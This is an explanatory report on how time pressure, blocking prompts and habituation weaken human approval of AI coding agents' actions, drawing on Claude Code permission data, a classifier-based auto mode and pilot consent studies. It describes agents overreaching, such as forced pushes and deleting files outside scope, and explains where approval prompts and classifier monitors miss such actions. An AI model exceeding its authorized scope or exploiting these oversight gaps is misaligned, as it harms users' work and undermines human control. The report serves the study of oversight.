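# How time pressure and blocking prompts affect human approval of AI agent actions

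## What an approval prompt asks of a person, and how to tell whether it works

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, without a person spelling out each step in advance. A chatbot returns text, but an agent can also use tools to run a command on a computer, write a file or send a request to an outside service. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, distinguish agents from chatbots by this use of tools, because tools can change the state of the world. Some of those changes are hard to undo, so many agents show an approval prompt, which requires a person to allow or deny a specific action before the agent carries it out. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found some form of approval prompt in 15 of the 21 agent products they surveyed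 as of April 2026.

### From proposal to action

The language model inside an agent only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and supplies the inputs. Ordinary software around the model, often called the harness, reads the message, runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text. The model then writes its next tool call, and one job can repeat this loop hundreds of times.

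Approval happens after an agent proposes a command and before the command runs. Suppose a developer tells an agent to tidy up a project before a release. The agent lists the folders, finds dozens of files ending in .tmp (an ending that programs often give to temporary files) and proposes a command that deletes them all. The files still exist at this point because the harness only holds a message containing the command, and something has to determine whether the command runs.

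*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order of checks. Deny rules come first and block dangerous actions unconditionally. Allow rules come next and let low-risk actions run without asking. A person decides the rest. The rules sort actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do, which is why the developer wasn't asked about listing the folders but is asked about the deletion. If the developer approves, the harness runs the command. If not, the refusal goes back to the agent, which can try another approach and may well return a minute later with a narrower command for the developer to judge.

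To answer well, the developer needs to know what the .tmp files contain and which folder the command will start from. Wang and colleagues use almost the same example to argue that the safety of deleting .tmp files depends on how the particular project is organised and how its owner works, which no list of forbidden commands can capture. The files may all be disposable, or one of them may be the only copy of a half-finished data export. Or the command may start from the wrong folder and also delete files in a neighbouring project, which would be overreach, an action that goes beyond the task the agent was given. The text of the command can look identical in the first two cases and nearly identical in the third.

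That is partly because a typical prompt shows the command but not its effects, so the person has to work them out in their head. Caper, a research system from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), tries to address this by first running each shell command in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the working environment, and showing an approver the observed effects.

Approvers also have to do this in the middle of other work. According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, each prompt requires the approver to judge the step with expertise, guess its side effects, understand the agent's overall plan, and remember what the agent has already done. Their paper argues a position and reports no experiment of its own, but the list is useful because it names work that a short prompt like "Allow this command?" doesn't mention.

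### Four features that usually arrive together

Two products can show the same question about the same .tmp files, yet the person's experience can differ considerably because of four design choices. Products tend to combine these choices, and people who complain about approval prompts tend to lump them together.

One design choice is whether the prompt blocks, meaning that it halts the agent's work, the person's work or both until somebody answers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally requested approval for every file write and shell command, and *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that this kept users from starting a large task and walking away. A prompt in a terminal window stops the agent but leaves the developer free to answer email while the job waits. A dialog box that covers the screen stops the developer too. A non-blocking request waits while other work continues.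 *Shall We Approve?* describes YoloFS, a system that lets an agent work on a staging copy of the file system and has a person review the accumulated changes before they become permanent. This is asynchronous review if the person can choose when to do it.

The next choice is whether to set a deadline, after which the person can no longer answer or the system decides without them. Many blocking prompts have none. The deletion request can stay on the screen all night without expiring or the files being deleted.

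The silence rule determines whether the system approves, denies, picks one of several options or keeps waiting if nobody answers. It is easily confused with the deadline, because a countdown implies that something will happen at zero without showing what. Suppose the .tmp prompt has a sixty-second deadline and the developer has gone to lunch. If silence counts as denial, the developer comes back to an unfinished task, but if it counts as approval, the files are gone. Some coding agents now put timers on their questions, and the silence rule is the first thing to check about those timers.

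The last feature is the button that is easiest to press. It may be the one that the Enter key selects, the large coloured one, or the only one that does not open a further menu. People call both this button and the silence rule "the default", which causes confusion. The silence rule decides the outcome when a person does nothing, while the easiest button usually decides it when a person does the minimum. Some prompts also offer an "always allow" button, which approves this request and every similar one to come. Wang and colleagues object that it silently widens what the agent may do, and a person who presses it to get rid of an interruption may not think of it as a security decision.

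Keeping the four apart matters when interpreting experiments. Suppose a team replaces a blocking prompt that has a sixty-second timer with a queue that people work through after lunch, and the reviews improve. The team has changed the blocking, the deadline and probably the silence rule at once, so the comparison can't show which change produced the improvement.

### Levels of automation, consent and exception

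Long before language models, engineers argued about whether a person or a machine should make the final decision. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and proposed ten levels of automation. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

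In the short version that most later writers use, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a narrowed set at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. From level 7 upward it acts first, and the levels differ in what it tells the person afterwards, with nothing reported at level 10.

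The ordinary .tmp prompt belongs at level 5. Adding a timer moves it to level 6 only if silence counts as approval. If silence counts as denial, the prompt stays at level 5, because the deletion still needs a yes. An allow rule that lets the agent delete .tmp files and mention it later puts those deletions at level 7, even if everything else the agent does stays at level 5.

The scale does not account for blocking or the easy button. An agent that stops work until the developer answers is at level 5, and so is one that files its request and works on the documentation while it waits. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Ben Shneiderman makes a related criticism. He calls the one-dimensional scale "mind-limiting" and wants designers to treat the amount of automation and the amount of human control as two separate quantities, both of which can be high. The textbook notes that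 Sheridan and Verplank never meant the levels as guidance for system design.

The same boundary separates two older terms, management by consent and management by exception. Under the first, the machine may act only after a person agrees, and under the second, it acts unless a person objects. Level 5 is management by consent, while level 6 and the higher levels at which the person can still step in are management by exception. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied management by exception in air traffic control, where planners had proposed giving aircraft more say over their own flight paths and making the controller a manager of exceptions.

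Consent is safer than exception when the person is absent, because nothing is deleted without an answer. But it is weaker than exception when a busy developer presses Enter on every prompt, since an inattentive person under exception at least leaves no record of having agreed. Hsu and colleagues account for this in their scheme for classifying agents at banks. An agent that needs approval for every material action gets the lower autonomy tier only if the approval logs show that people take time, edit some proposals and reject others. If the logs show reflexive acceptance, the agent goes into the next tier up, with agents that handle the whole task and turn to a person only when something is uncertain or hazardous, even if its settings still require approval for every material action.

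### The trouble with approval rates

The easiest number for products to collect is the approval rate, the share of prompts that people allow. A very high rate may mean that people are approving reflexively, but it may equally mean that nearly everything the agent proposed was fine.

If 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe, a perfect reviewer denies those 10 and approves the other 990, for an approval rate of 99%. Suppose a second reviewer catches only 13.6% of unsafe actions, a figure from a test of Claude Code in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and wrongly denies 2% of safe ones, which is an assumed but plausible rate. This reviewer denies between one and two of the unsafe requests and about 20 of the safe ones, and so approves about 979 requests, or 98%. The perfect reviewer's approval rate is only about one percentage point higher.

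Four terms keep the bookkeeping straight. The catch rate, H, is the share of unsafe actions that the reviewer denies. The unsafe approval rate is the rest, 1 − H. The false denial rate, F, is the share of safe actions that the reviewer denies. If p is the share of requests that are unsafe, then

approval rate = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − H).

When p is 1%, raising the catch rate from zero to 100% changes the approval rate by exactly one percentage point. A small change in F, because someone is in a bad mood or the commands are hard to read, would hide that effect. In ordinary use, we have only the approval rate from which to work out p, F and the catch rate.

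Comparisons between products are worse still, because the allow rules change p. Suppose a new rule lets through 900 of the 990 safe requests without a prompt. Each reviewer now sees 100 requests, 10 of them unsafe. The poor reviewer approves about 97% of them, and a perfect reviewer's approval rate drops to 90%, even though neither has changed how they judge requests.

### Telling safe from unsafe, and leaning toward yes

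Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks where people must pick signals out of noise, splits a reviewer's performance into two parts: how well they distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones, and how readily they deny requests. In this model, every request gives the reviewer some impression of danger. Unsafe requests seem more dangerous on average, but the impressions vary, so the ranges for safe and unsafe requests overlap. The reviewer denies any request that seems more dangerous than a certain cutoff.

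Two questions follow. How far apart are the averages, and where is the cutoff? With denial of an unsafe action counted as the hit, the standard formulas are

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a distance on the bell curve, in standard deviations: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(2%) is about −2.05. The formulas assume that impressions of safe requests follow a bell curve centred on 0, and that impressions of unsafe ones follow a curve of the same width centred on d'. If the cutoff is at k, the share of safe requests above it gives z(F) = −k, and the share of unsafe ones gives z(H) = d' − k, so z(H) − z(F) = d'. The midpoint between the two curves is d'/2, and c is the cutoff's distance from that midpoint, k − d'/2, which equals −[z(H) + z(F)]/2.

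In words, d' measures how well the reviewer tells safe from unsafe. Zero means no better than chance. The second number, c, measures which way the reviewer leans, and a positive c means leaning toward approval. Here are four reviewers with the same 1,000 requests:

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False denial rate | Requests approved | Unsafe actions approved | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 990 | 0 | no finite value | no finite value |
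| Careful | 90% | 1.2% | 979 | 1 | 3.54 | 0.49 |
| Poor | 13.6% | 2% | 979 | 8.6 | 0.96 | 1.58 |
| Denies 2% at random | 2% | 2% | 980 | 9.8 | 0 | 2.05 |

(The formula doesn't work for the perfect reviewer because z(100%) is infinite. With real data, analysts usually adjust such rates slightly away from 0% or 100%.) The last three reviewers have nearly the same approval rate, even though one of them is not reading the prompts.

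A careful reviewer can have a positive c. When 99 requests in 100 are safe, it is sensible to lean toward approval, and how far to lean depends on the stakes. In this model the best cutoff satisfies c = ln(β)/d', where β is the ratio of safe to unsafe requests multiplied by the harm of a wrong denial and divided by the harm of an unsafe approval. The poor reviewer's cutoff makes sense only if approving an unsafe action is about 22 times as bad as refusing a safe one. That ratio may be about right when the risk is losing a few .tmp files, but it seems much too low for a production database.

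Separating d' from c matters most for time pressure, which could affect either. Suppose a reviewer with plenty of time has a d' of 2 and a c of 0.5, which means catching 69% of unsafe actions and wrongly denying 6.7% of safe ones. Under a deadline, the catch rate drops to 31%. If the false denial rate also falls, to 0.6%, then d' is still 2 and c has risen to 1.5. The reviewer can still distinguish unsafe actions from safe ones as well as before, but is more willing to approve. If the false denial rate stays at 6.7%, d' has halved to 1, and the reviewer is worse at telling them apart. (Here c also rises, to 1, because the midpoint between the curves has moved while the cutoff has not.) A gentler rule for unanswered prompts, or a change in which button is easiest to press, might help the first reviewer. The second needs more time or a better description of what the command will do. If a study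 reports only the catch rate, readers can't tell which change occurred, and if it reports only approvals, they may not notice either one.

### Seeded actions

All this requires knowing which requests were unsafe. In daily use, people mostly don't know, because the agent's real mistakes are rare and people tend to discover them late or not at all. Testers can address this with seeded actions, which are known unsafe requests that they place among ordinary ones. They write each request to look like something the agent might propose, show it to the reviewer in the usual prompt, and record the answer. They also intercept the action so that nothing runs even if the reviewer approves it.

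Hsu and colleagues suggest a routine version of this for banks. Testers would occasionally inject a proposed action that is harmless but materially wrong, intercept it, and record whether the reviewer noticed. The paper presents this as a test for habituation, the weakening of a person's response to a prompt they have seen many times. Hsu and colleagues also suggest tracking how long people take to approve actions and how often they edit or reject them. These logs are easy to collect and can reveal the worst cases, such as a shell command approved in half a second, which is too little time to read it. However, they cannot show that a reviewer who pauses for ten seconds would have caught an error.

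A catch rate based on a few seeds is imprecise. If a team plants 20 and its reviewers catch 3, the catch rate is 15%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. More seeds would narrow the interval, but reviewers who keep meeting them will start to expect them and probably read more carefully than usual. The catch rate may also depend on how hard the seeds are to spot. Reviewers can catch a command that wipes the whole disk by looking at the screen, but they have to understand what they are looking at to catch one that deletes the right kind of file in the wrong folder, so the two catch rates could be far apart. If each reviewer gets only one seed, the group's catch rate also can't show whether some reviewers are better than others. A rate of 13.6% could mean that everyone has about a one-in-seven chance of noticing a seed, or that one person in seven notices nearly all of them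 and the others almost none. More training might help in the first case, and better choice of reviewers in the second.

Unsafe seeds also supply only one of the two rates needed to calculate d' and c. The other, the false denial rate, has to come from safe requests. Treating every unseeded request as safe and counting the denials can overstate this rate, because some of those requests are unsafe and were correctly denied. In the table's example, this method gives 2.1% for both reviewers. That is close to the poor reviewer's true rate of 2%, but well above the careful reviewer's 1.2%, because nearly half of the careful reviewer's denials were correct. Checking the denied requests by hand fixes this, and in the example there are only about 21 of them in each log.

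## Claude Code: permission prompts that hold up the work

Anthropic has published an approval rate from ordinary use of Claude Code and a catch rate from a test with seeded actions. It based its argument for removing most approval prompts partly on these figures. Starting August 14, 2026, it removed most prompts by default for new sessions on its individual and team plans.

### Stop, ask, wait

The older behaviour is still available as a setting called Manual mode. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, Claude Code in this mode can read files in the project folder and run a built-in set of read-only commands without asking. It stops to ask before it edits a file, runs any other shell command, searches the web or fetches most web pages. The prompt for a shell command shows a short description, the command itself and up to four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again about commands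 like this one; yes, and switch to auto mode; and no.

Three of those four answers let the command run, and two of those three also reduce later prompts. For a shell command, "don't ask again" applies permanently in that repository (the project's code and its history). For file edits, it lasts until the session ends.

Refusing a permission prompt takes more effort than approving it. A developer can approve with one keypress, and Claude Code continues. If the developer chooses No without a comment, Claude Code ends its turn and waits until the developer types something. If the developer adds a reason, it carries on and can try another route. Keeping the work going after a refusal therefore requires typing a message, which may make a hurried person more likely to approve.

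The prompt waits until someone answers, so any time pressure comes from the developer's own schedule and from knowing that the agent is idle.

### Approving 97% of commands and 61% of plans

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, the approval rate was 97%. Anthropic took this as a sign that many users were approving prompts reflexively, but conceded that most prompts were probably for safe, routine commands.

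Refusals had fallen from 7% of prompts to 3%. This may reflect growing carelessness, but neither article specifies which users or what period its figure covers. Anthropic also released new models in between, so the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands. The group of people answering prompts had also changed by August, because many who disliked prompts had found ways to stop seeing them.

In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules allow any shell command. Others allow any command that starts with the name of an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic gives 5% for the unlimited rules and another 43% for the interpreter rules but doesn't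 make clear what these are percentages of. The share of users who had in effect switched off their shell prompts was nearly half if these are percentages of all users, or about a quarter if they are percentages of those who wrote rules.

A quarter of interactive sessions also started in bypass mode, which skips nearly all prompts, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Actions in bypass sessions don't count toward the 97%, since users saw no prompts for them. These sessions matter more for safety than a few points on the approval rate, because a prompt gives even a distracted person some chance of catching a dangerous command.

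Anthropic contrasts the 3% refusal rate with the rate in plan mode, where Claude studies a project and writes a plan before it changes any code. Users reject 39% of these plans. However, the button for rejecting one reads "No, keep planning", and users who press it then tell Claude what to change. Many rejections are probably requests for changes, such as using a different library, rather than objections to something dangerous, so the 39% is weak evidence of how well people spot unsafe plans.

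It does show that Claude Code's users are willing to refuse a prompt that has stopped the agent. Claude normally can't make edits until the user approves its plan, just as it can't run a command until the user approves it, so blocking alone can't explain a refusal rate of 3%. More likely, the rate is low because command prompts come far more often than plans and each one gives the user much less to disagree with.

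### Developers on approving in a hurry

Approval logs don't record what people were thinking, so several research groups have asked users directly. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, 12 of whom used Claude Code, and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

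The interviewees described several kinds of pressure that are easy to confuse. One complained that agents are no longer faster if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to deliver. A third worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests, which sounds like habituation. Only the second was short of time in the usual sense, so a longer deadline would not have helped the other two.

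In the survey, 76.6% of respondents also said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests. If that were accurate, they should catch most plainly destructive commands.

Surveys probably undercount how often people accept AI work without checking it, because people can't report lapses they didn't notice. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had done this. One said that rushing made them "more mindless". Another thought they might not notice it happening when they were really busy, and several had realised only when something went wrong.

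*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports an August and September 2026 survey of 203 developers about seven types of agent action. Of the respondents, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

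Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The association persisted after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. The survey was done at a single point in time, so it can't show that awareness makes people careless, and approving a familiar, low-risk command at a glance can be sensible. But the result suggests that more warnings about risk won't fix the problem.

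The survey's one result on interruptions is that developers who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding to handle were somewhat more likely to agree that they approved code they didn't fully understand. The correlation is weak (0.22, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and it concerns approving finished code rather than commands.

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), who built the YoloFS staging system, collected 290 public reports of agents destroying, corrupting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Claude Code accounted for 97 of the reports. The researchers judged that weak user review contributed to 105 cases. In 80 of those, the actions had gone through automatically, for example because the user had turned prompts off. In 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the action. These counts add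 up to 111, so six cases apparently involved both problems. One prompt showed only `python3 setup.py`, a routine-looking command that ran code hidden in the script.

These reports can't yield an error rate, because people rarely file one when no files are lost. Still, users had more often disabled the prompts than approved one they couldn't interpret. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the hundreds of prompts a single session can produce. If they are right, prompts that interrupt too often can do harm even when people understand them, because people end up disabling them.

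### A second model in the approver's seat

Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026 as an option for Team customers. It hands the approval decision to a classifier, a second language model that judges an action before it runs. Claude Code applies the user's own rules first, but ignores any allow rule broad enough to run arbitrary programs. Claude can then read files and edit the project's own files without a check, on the reasoning that developers can review and undo those edits through version control. The classifier checks nearly everything else.

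The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans toward blocking. Anything it flags goes to a slower second stage that reasons before deciding. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and withholds the results of tool calls because an attacker may have planted instructions in them.

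When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and keeps working, looking for a safer route. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code also notifies the user and adds the action to a list of recent blocks, where the user can approve it so that Claude may retry. This is in effect a non-blocking request that is denied if the user doesn't respond. However, any action the classifier allows runs without a person's consent.

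In its March tests, Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls from its own employees. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases of overreach. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to a forced push, which can overwrite shared work.

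Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action. Whether it is an improvement for everyone else depends on how well they review, which a 93% approval rate doesn't measure.

### One dangerous command each

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a special test environment. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but didn't know which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, one ordinary permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it ran nothing harmful, and the vendor recorded the answer. Anthropic also had auto mode evaluate the same commands.

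The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. So the testers and auto mode both blocked 137 commands (143 − 6), and neither blocked the remaining 110.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
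| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

One might hope that people and classifiers make different mistakes, so that each would cover for the other. Here they hardly did. Testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If a command had needed approval from both, the combined catch rate would have been 89.6%, barely better than auto mode alone. (A person who saw only a handful of prompts a day might of course read them more closely than these testers did.)

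With over a thousand testers, the 95% confidence interval for the 13.6% human catch rate is about 12% to 16%, so chance is a minor concern. It is harder to tell what the rate measures.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers can leave it running on long tasks. It hasn't published the dangerous commands or how many different ones there were. If it reused a small set, the results generalize less well to other dangerous commands than the number of testers suggests. The testers' expertise is also unclear, because they are described as paid professional testers in Anthropic's text but as paid developers in the caption of its chart, which Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his software blog. Willison found the general result easy to believe but noted that auto mode still let 11% of the commands through.

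The testers also had little to lose. A command that deletes somebody else's practice project in a test environment might reasonably look harmless, whereas developers at their own desks could lose a week's work. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual. Nobody knows which effect is stronger, so the 13.6% is a poor guide to the exact catch rate in real use.

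Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether some testers were more vigilant than others. Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands. If they refused 3% of them, the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse prompts in general, their d' was about 0.8, a weak but real ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones. If they refused 13.6% of safe commands, the same rate as for dangerous ones, they did no better than chance.

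The biggest gap in the evidence on time pressure and blocking is that all the testers worked under the same conditions. The published comparison replaces the person with a classifier but doesn't vary when or how a person decides. A study of blocking would randomly assign some testers to answer the same requests from a queue after finishing a task, and a study of time pressure would give some testers a deadline. Without such groups, readers can't tell from the 13.6% whether people missed the commands because the prompt held up their work, because they were hurrying, or because they couldn't read shell commands.

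### Did the prompts wear people down?

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts.

How much this result shows depends on how the vendor chose when to swap the prompt, and Anthropic says only that the swap came partway through. If the vendor always swapped it near the middle of a session, the late group would contain only people with long sessions, who may have had harder tasks or been fast clickers from the start. Choosing the moment at random within each session would only partly solve this, because a tester whose session ended after 30 prompts could never land in the late group. A fair test would include only sessions long enough for either position and randomly assign each an early or late swap.

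It seems less likely that the late commands were harder to spot, because auto mode blocked about the same share of commands however long the session had run. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in the late group, but even if there were only 100, a 5% catch rate would have a confidence interval of roughly 2% to 11%, well below 17%.

The decline is probably real, and it is consistent with habituation. But the more prompts people have seen, the longer they have been working, so tiredness or a wish to finish could also explain it. Fewer prompts should help if the cause is habituation, but a tired person may need a break.

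### When the danger depends on unstated rules

The 89% for auto mode also needs qualifying, because it comes from commands that were clearly dangerous. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks where it was harder to tell what the user had authorized. In one, the user asked to have old experiment files removed without saying whose, and only removing the user's own files counted as authorized.

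On these tasks, Claude Code's classifier blocked 11 of 24 actions that went beyond the permitted scope (46%) and 19 of 52 that stayed within it (37%). This gives a d' of about 0.2, which is barely better than guessing.

The classifier mostly lacked the information to do better. Across the three coding agents in the study, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added a sentence to each request setting out its limits and resubmitted the same actions. Claude Code's classifier now missed 8% of the out-of-scope actions instead of 67%, and its wrongful blocks fell from 42% to 2%. (The classifier doesn't always answer the same way twice, which is why the starting figures differ from the ones above.)

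A person who knows that a colleague's files are off limits has the information that the classifier lacked. Yang and colleagues didn't test human reviewers, so it is unknown whether a developer would remember that rule on the fiftieth prompt. But the comparison with Anthropic's testers could give a different result for actions whose danger depends on something only the user knows.

### What flagged sessions can show

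From May to June 2026, Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

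These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the pipeline flags as well as on how often serious harm occurs. For example, each mode could have 10,000 sessions, with serious harm in ten. If the pipeline caught all ten in both modes but also flagged 149 harmless manual sessions and 407 harmless auto mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3% (10 in 159) for manual and 2.4% (10 in 417) for auto mode. The two modes would be equally safe, and the whole gap would come from false alarms. That could happen if, say, the classifier's blocks made a session more likely to be flagged. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions ran in each mode or how many the pipeline flagged.

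Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was still optional. Anthropic had advised people to keep reviewing actions themselves on high-stakes infrastructure, so anyone who followed that advice did their riskiest work in manual sessions. However, the comparison may understate auto mode's safety, because its sessions can run longer without interruption, so each may contain more actions and more chances for something to go wrong. The comparison gives some reassurance that auto mode wasn't causing widespread serious damage, but it can't show that auto mode prevented any.

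### When the prompts come back

Auto mode pauses when the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Claude Code then shows ordinary permission prompts again, and approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. Approval is again the quickest way to end the interruption, although these prompts follow several actions that the classifier considered risky. Users can also write "ask" rules that force a prompt for particular commands, or switch to Manual mode at any time.

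Some users switch modes for particular jobs. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer at Nuro, an Anthropic customer, who runs three or four auto mode sessions in parallel and checks in when he needs to. He goes back to approving each step when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request on his behalf.

Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, starting with version 2.1.283. Aleinikov (2026) described that version in *Claude Code Modes Compared* on September 28. On October 22, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would also default to auto mode a week later on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in Manual mode by default.

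From version 2.1.302, the same is true of scripts that run Claude Code without choosing a mode. These runs may have nobody at the keyboard to answer a prompt, and Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless a rule or another program has approved it.

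## Airline pilots asked to consent to automated actions

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested pilots' consent to automated actions and varied the time pressure, which Anthropic's test of Claude Code didn't do. They asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have led the pilot to refuse or correct what the aircraft's automation was about to do.

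### How a clearance becomes a request for approval

A clearance is a controller's authorization to fly a given route or altitude. Traditionally, the controller speaks it over the radio, and the pilot reads it back and enters it into the aircraft's automated systems. By the early 1990s, American aviation authorities were planning to send clearances over a data link, as digital messages shown on a cockpit screen. The aircraft could then load the clearance automatically, and the pilot would only need to authorize it. This arrangement is called management by consent, and the pilot's decision closely resembles that of a person answering an AI agent's approval prompt.

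A coding agent can stop until somebody answers, but an aircraft keeps flying while the pilot decides, so the request is non-blocking in that sense. The time pressure comes from the descent, because a delayed answer leaves less height and distance for carrying out the clearance. The experiment therefore tests time pressure without the halt that usually accompanies an agent's prompt.

Olson and Sarter varied the time pressure, the type of conflict, and whether the clearance was displayed as text or graphics. Their conference paper, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999), defines two types of conflict.

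In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is faulty. It may contradict another restriction or regulation that applies to the flight, or make no sense given where the aircraft is. For example, a controller might tell an aircraft at 11,000 feet to "descend" to 13,000. If the pilot accepts and the automation takes 13,000 feet as its target, the aircraft will climb.

In an implementation conflict, the clearance is sound but the automation carries it out wrongly. It may do less or more than the pilot expected, or do the job in an undesirable way. A pilot can check the clearance carefully and still miss the problem.

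Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, gives an example from the 757. The flight computer stores a landing runway and a list of altitude limits for the descent. When a pilot enters a different runway, the computer deletes those limits. Its designers assumed that a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction, which would make the old limits useless. But sometimes the controller wants the aircraft to switch to a parallel runway and still expects it to respect every limit. If the pilot doesn't notice the deletion, the aircraft can violate an altitude limit even though the pilot entered the runway the controller asked for.

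### More misses under time pressure

Pilots often failed to notice the conflicts, especially under time pressure, so they didn't refuse or correct the automation's actions. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected.

In the summary, Olson describes the effect of time pressure as significant, but doesn't give detection rates by condition or how long the pilots had. The result therefore supports the claim that hurrying lowers the detection rate, but provides no figure to compare with the 13.6% for Anthropic's testers.

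Olson explains the effect by citing Edland and Svenson's review of research on hurried decisions. People short of time use less information, or use it more superficially. They give more weight to the sources they consider most important and tend to stick to one strategy. This approach can work well when the decisive fact is prominent, but a deleted altitude limit may be on a page that a hurried pilot never opens.

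He illustrates the danger with the crash of American Airlines Flight 965, a 757, near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The crew had accepted an unexpected offer of a straight-in approach, which left them little time to prepare. They meant to fly to a point called Rozo but entered "R", which the flight computer matched to a radio beacon near Bogotá, about 100 miles in the wrong direction. The aircraft turned almost all the way round while descending among mountains, and the crew took nearly a minute to notice. The pilots gave the faulty instruction themselves rather than consenting to one, but they had the same difficulty noticing under pressure that the automation was doing something they hadn't intended.

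The published findings don't include how often pilots refused sound clearances, so it is unclear whether hurried pilots were worse at recognising a bad clearance or just more willing to accept one. Olson and Sarter's explanation for the misses in general suggests that pilots had trouble recognising bad clearances. They concluded that the automation gave poor feedback and that pilots had trouble predicting what it would do, based on the pilots' performance and what they said aloud as they flew. A pilot who doesn't see a conflict can't weigh whether to refuse because of it. But time pressure could also have made pilots more willing to accept a bad clearance.

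The pilots probably did better than they would on an ordinary day, because every descent contained a conflict. After two or three such descents, a sensible pilot would start looking for the next problem. Developers have much less reason to be suspicious, because nearly everything an agent proposes is safe.

The pilots also had professional training, and in real flights their own lives depend on such decisions. This makes it hard to attribute their misses to ignorance or indifference, which are both plausible explanations for the testers in Anthropic's study. Developers supervising coding agents would probably miss problems in a hurry too, since there is little reason to think they would be better than pilots at noticing them. The size of the effect may differ, because developers can often take as long as they like over a command but may also know much less about it than a 757 pilot knows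 about a descent.

### Looking only where one expects a change

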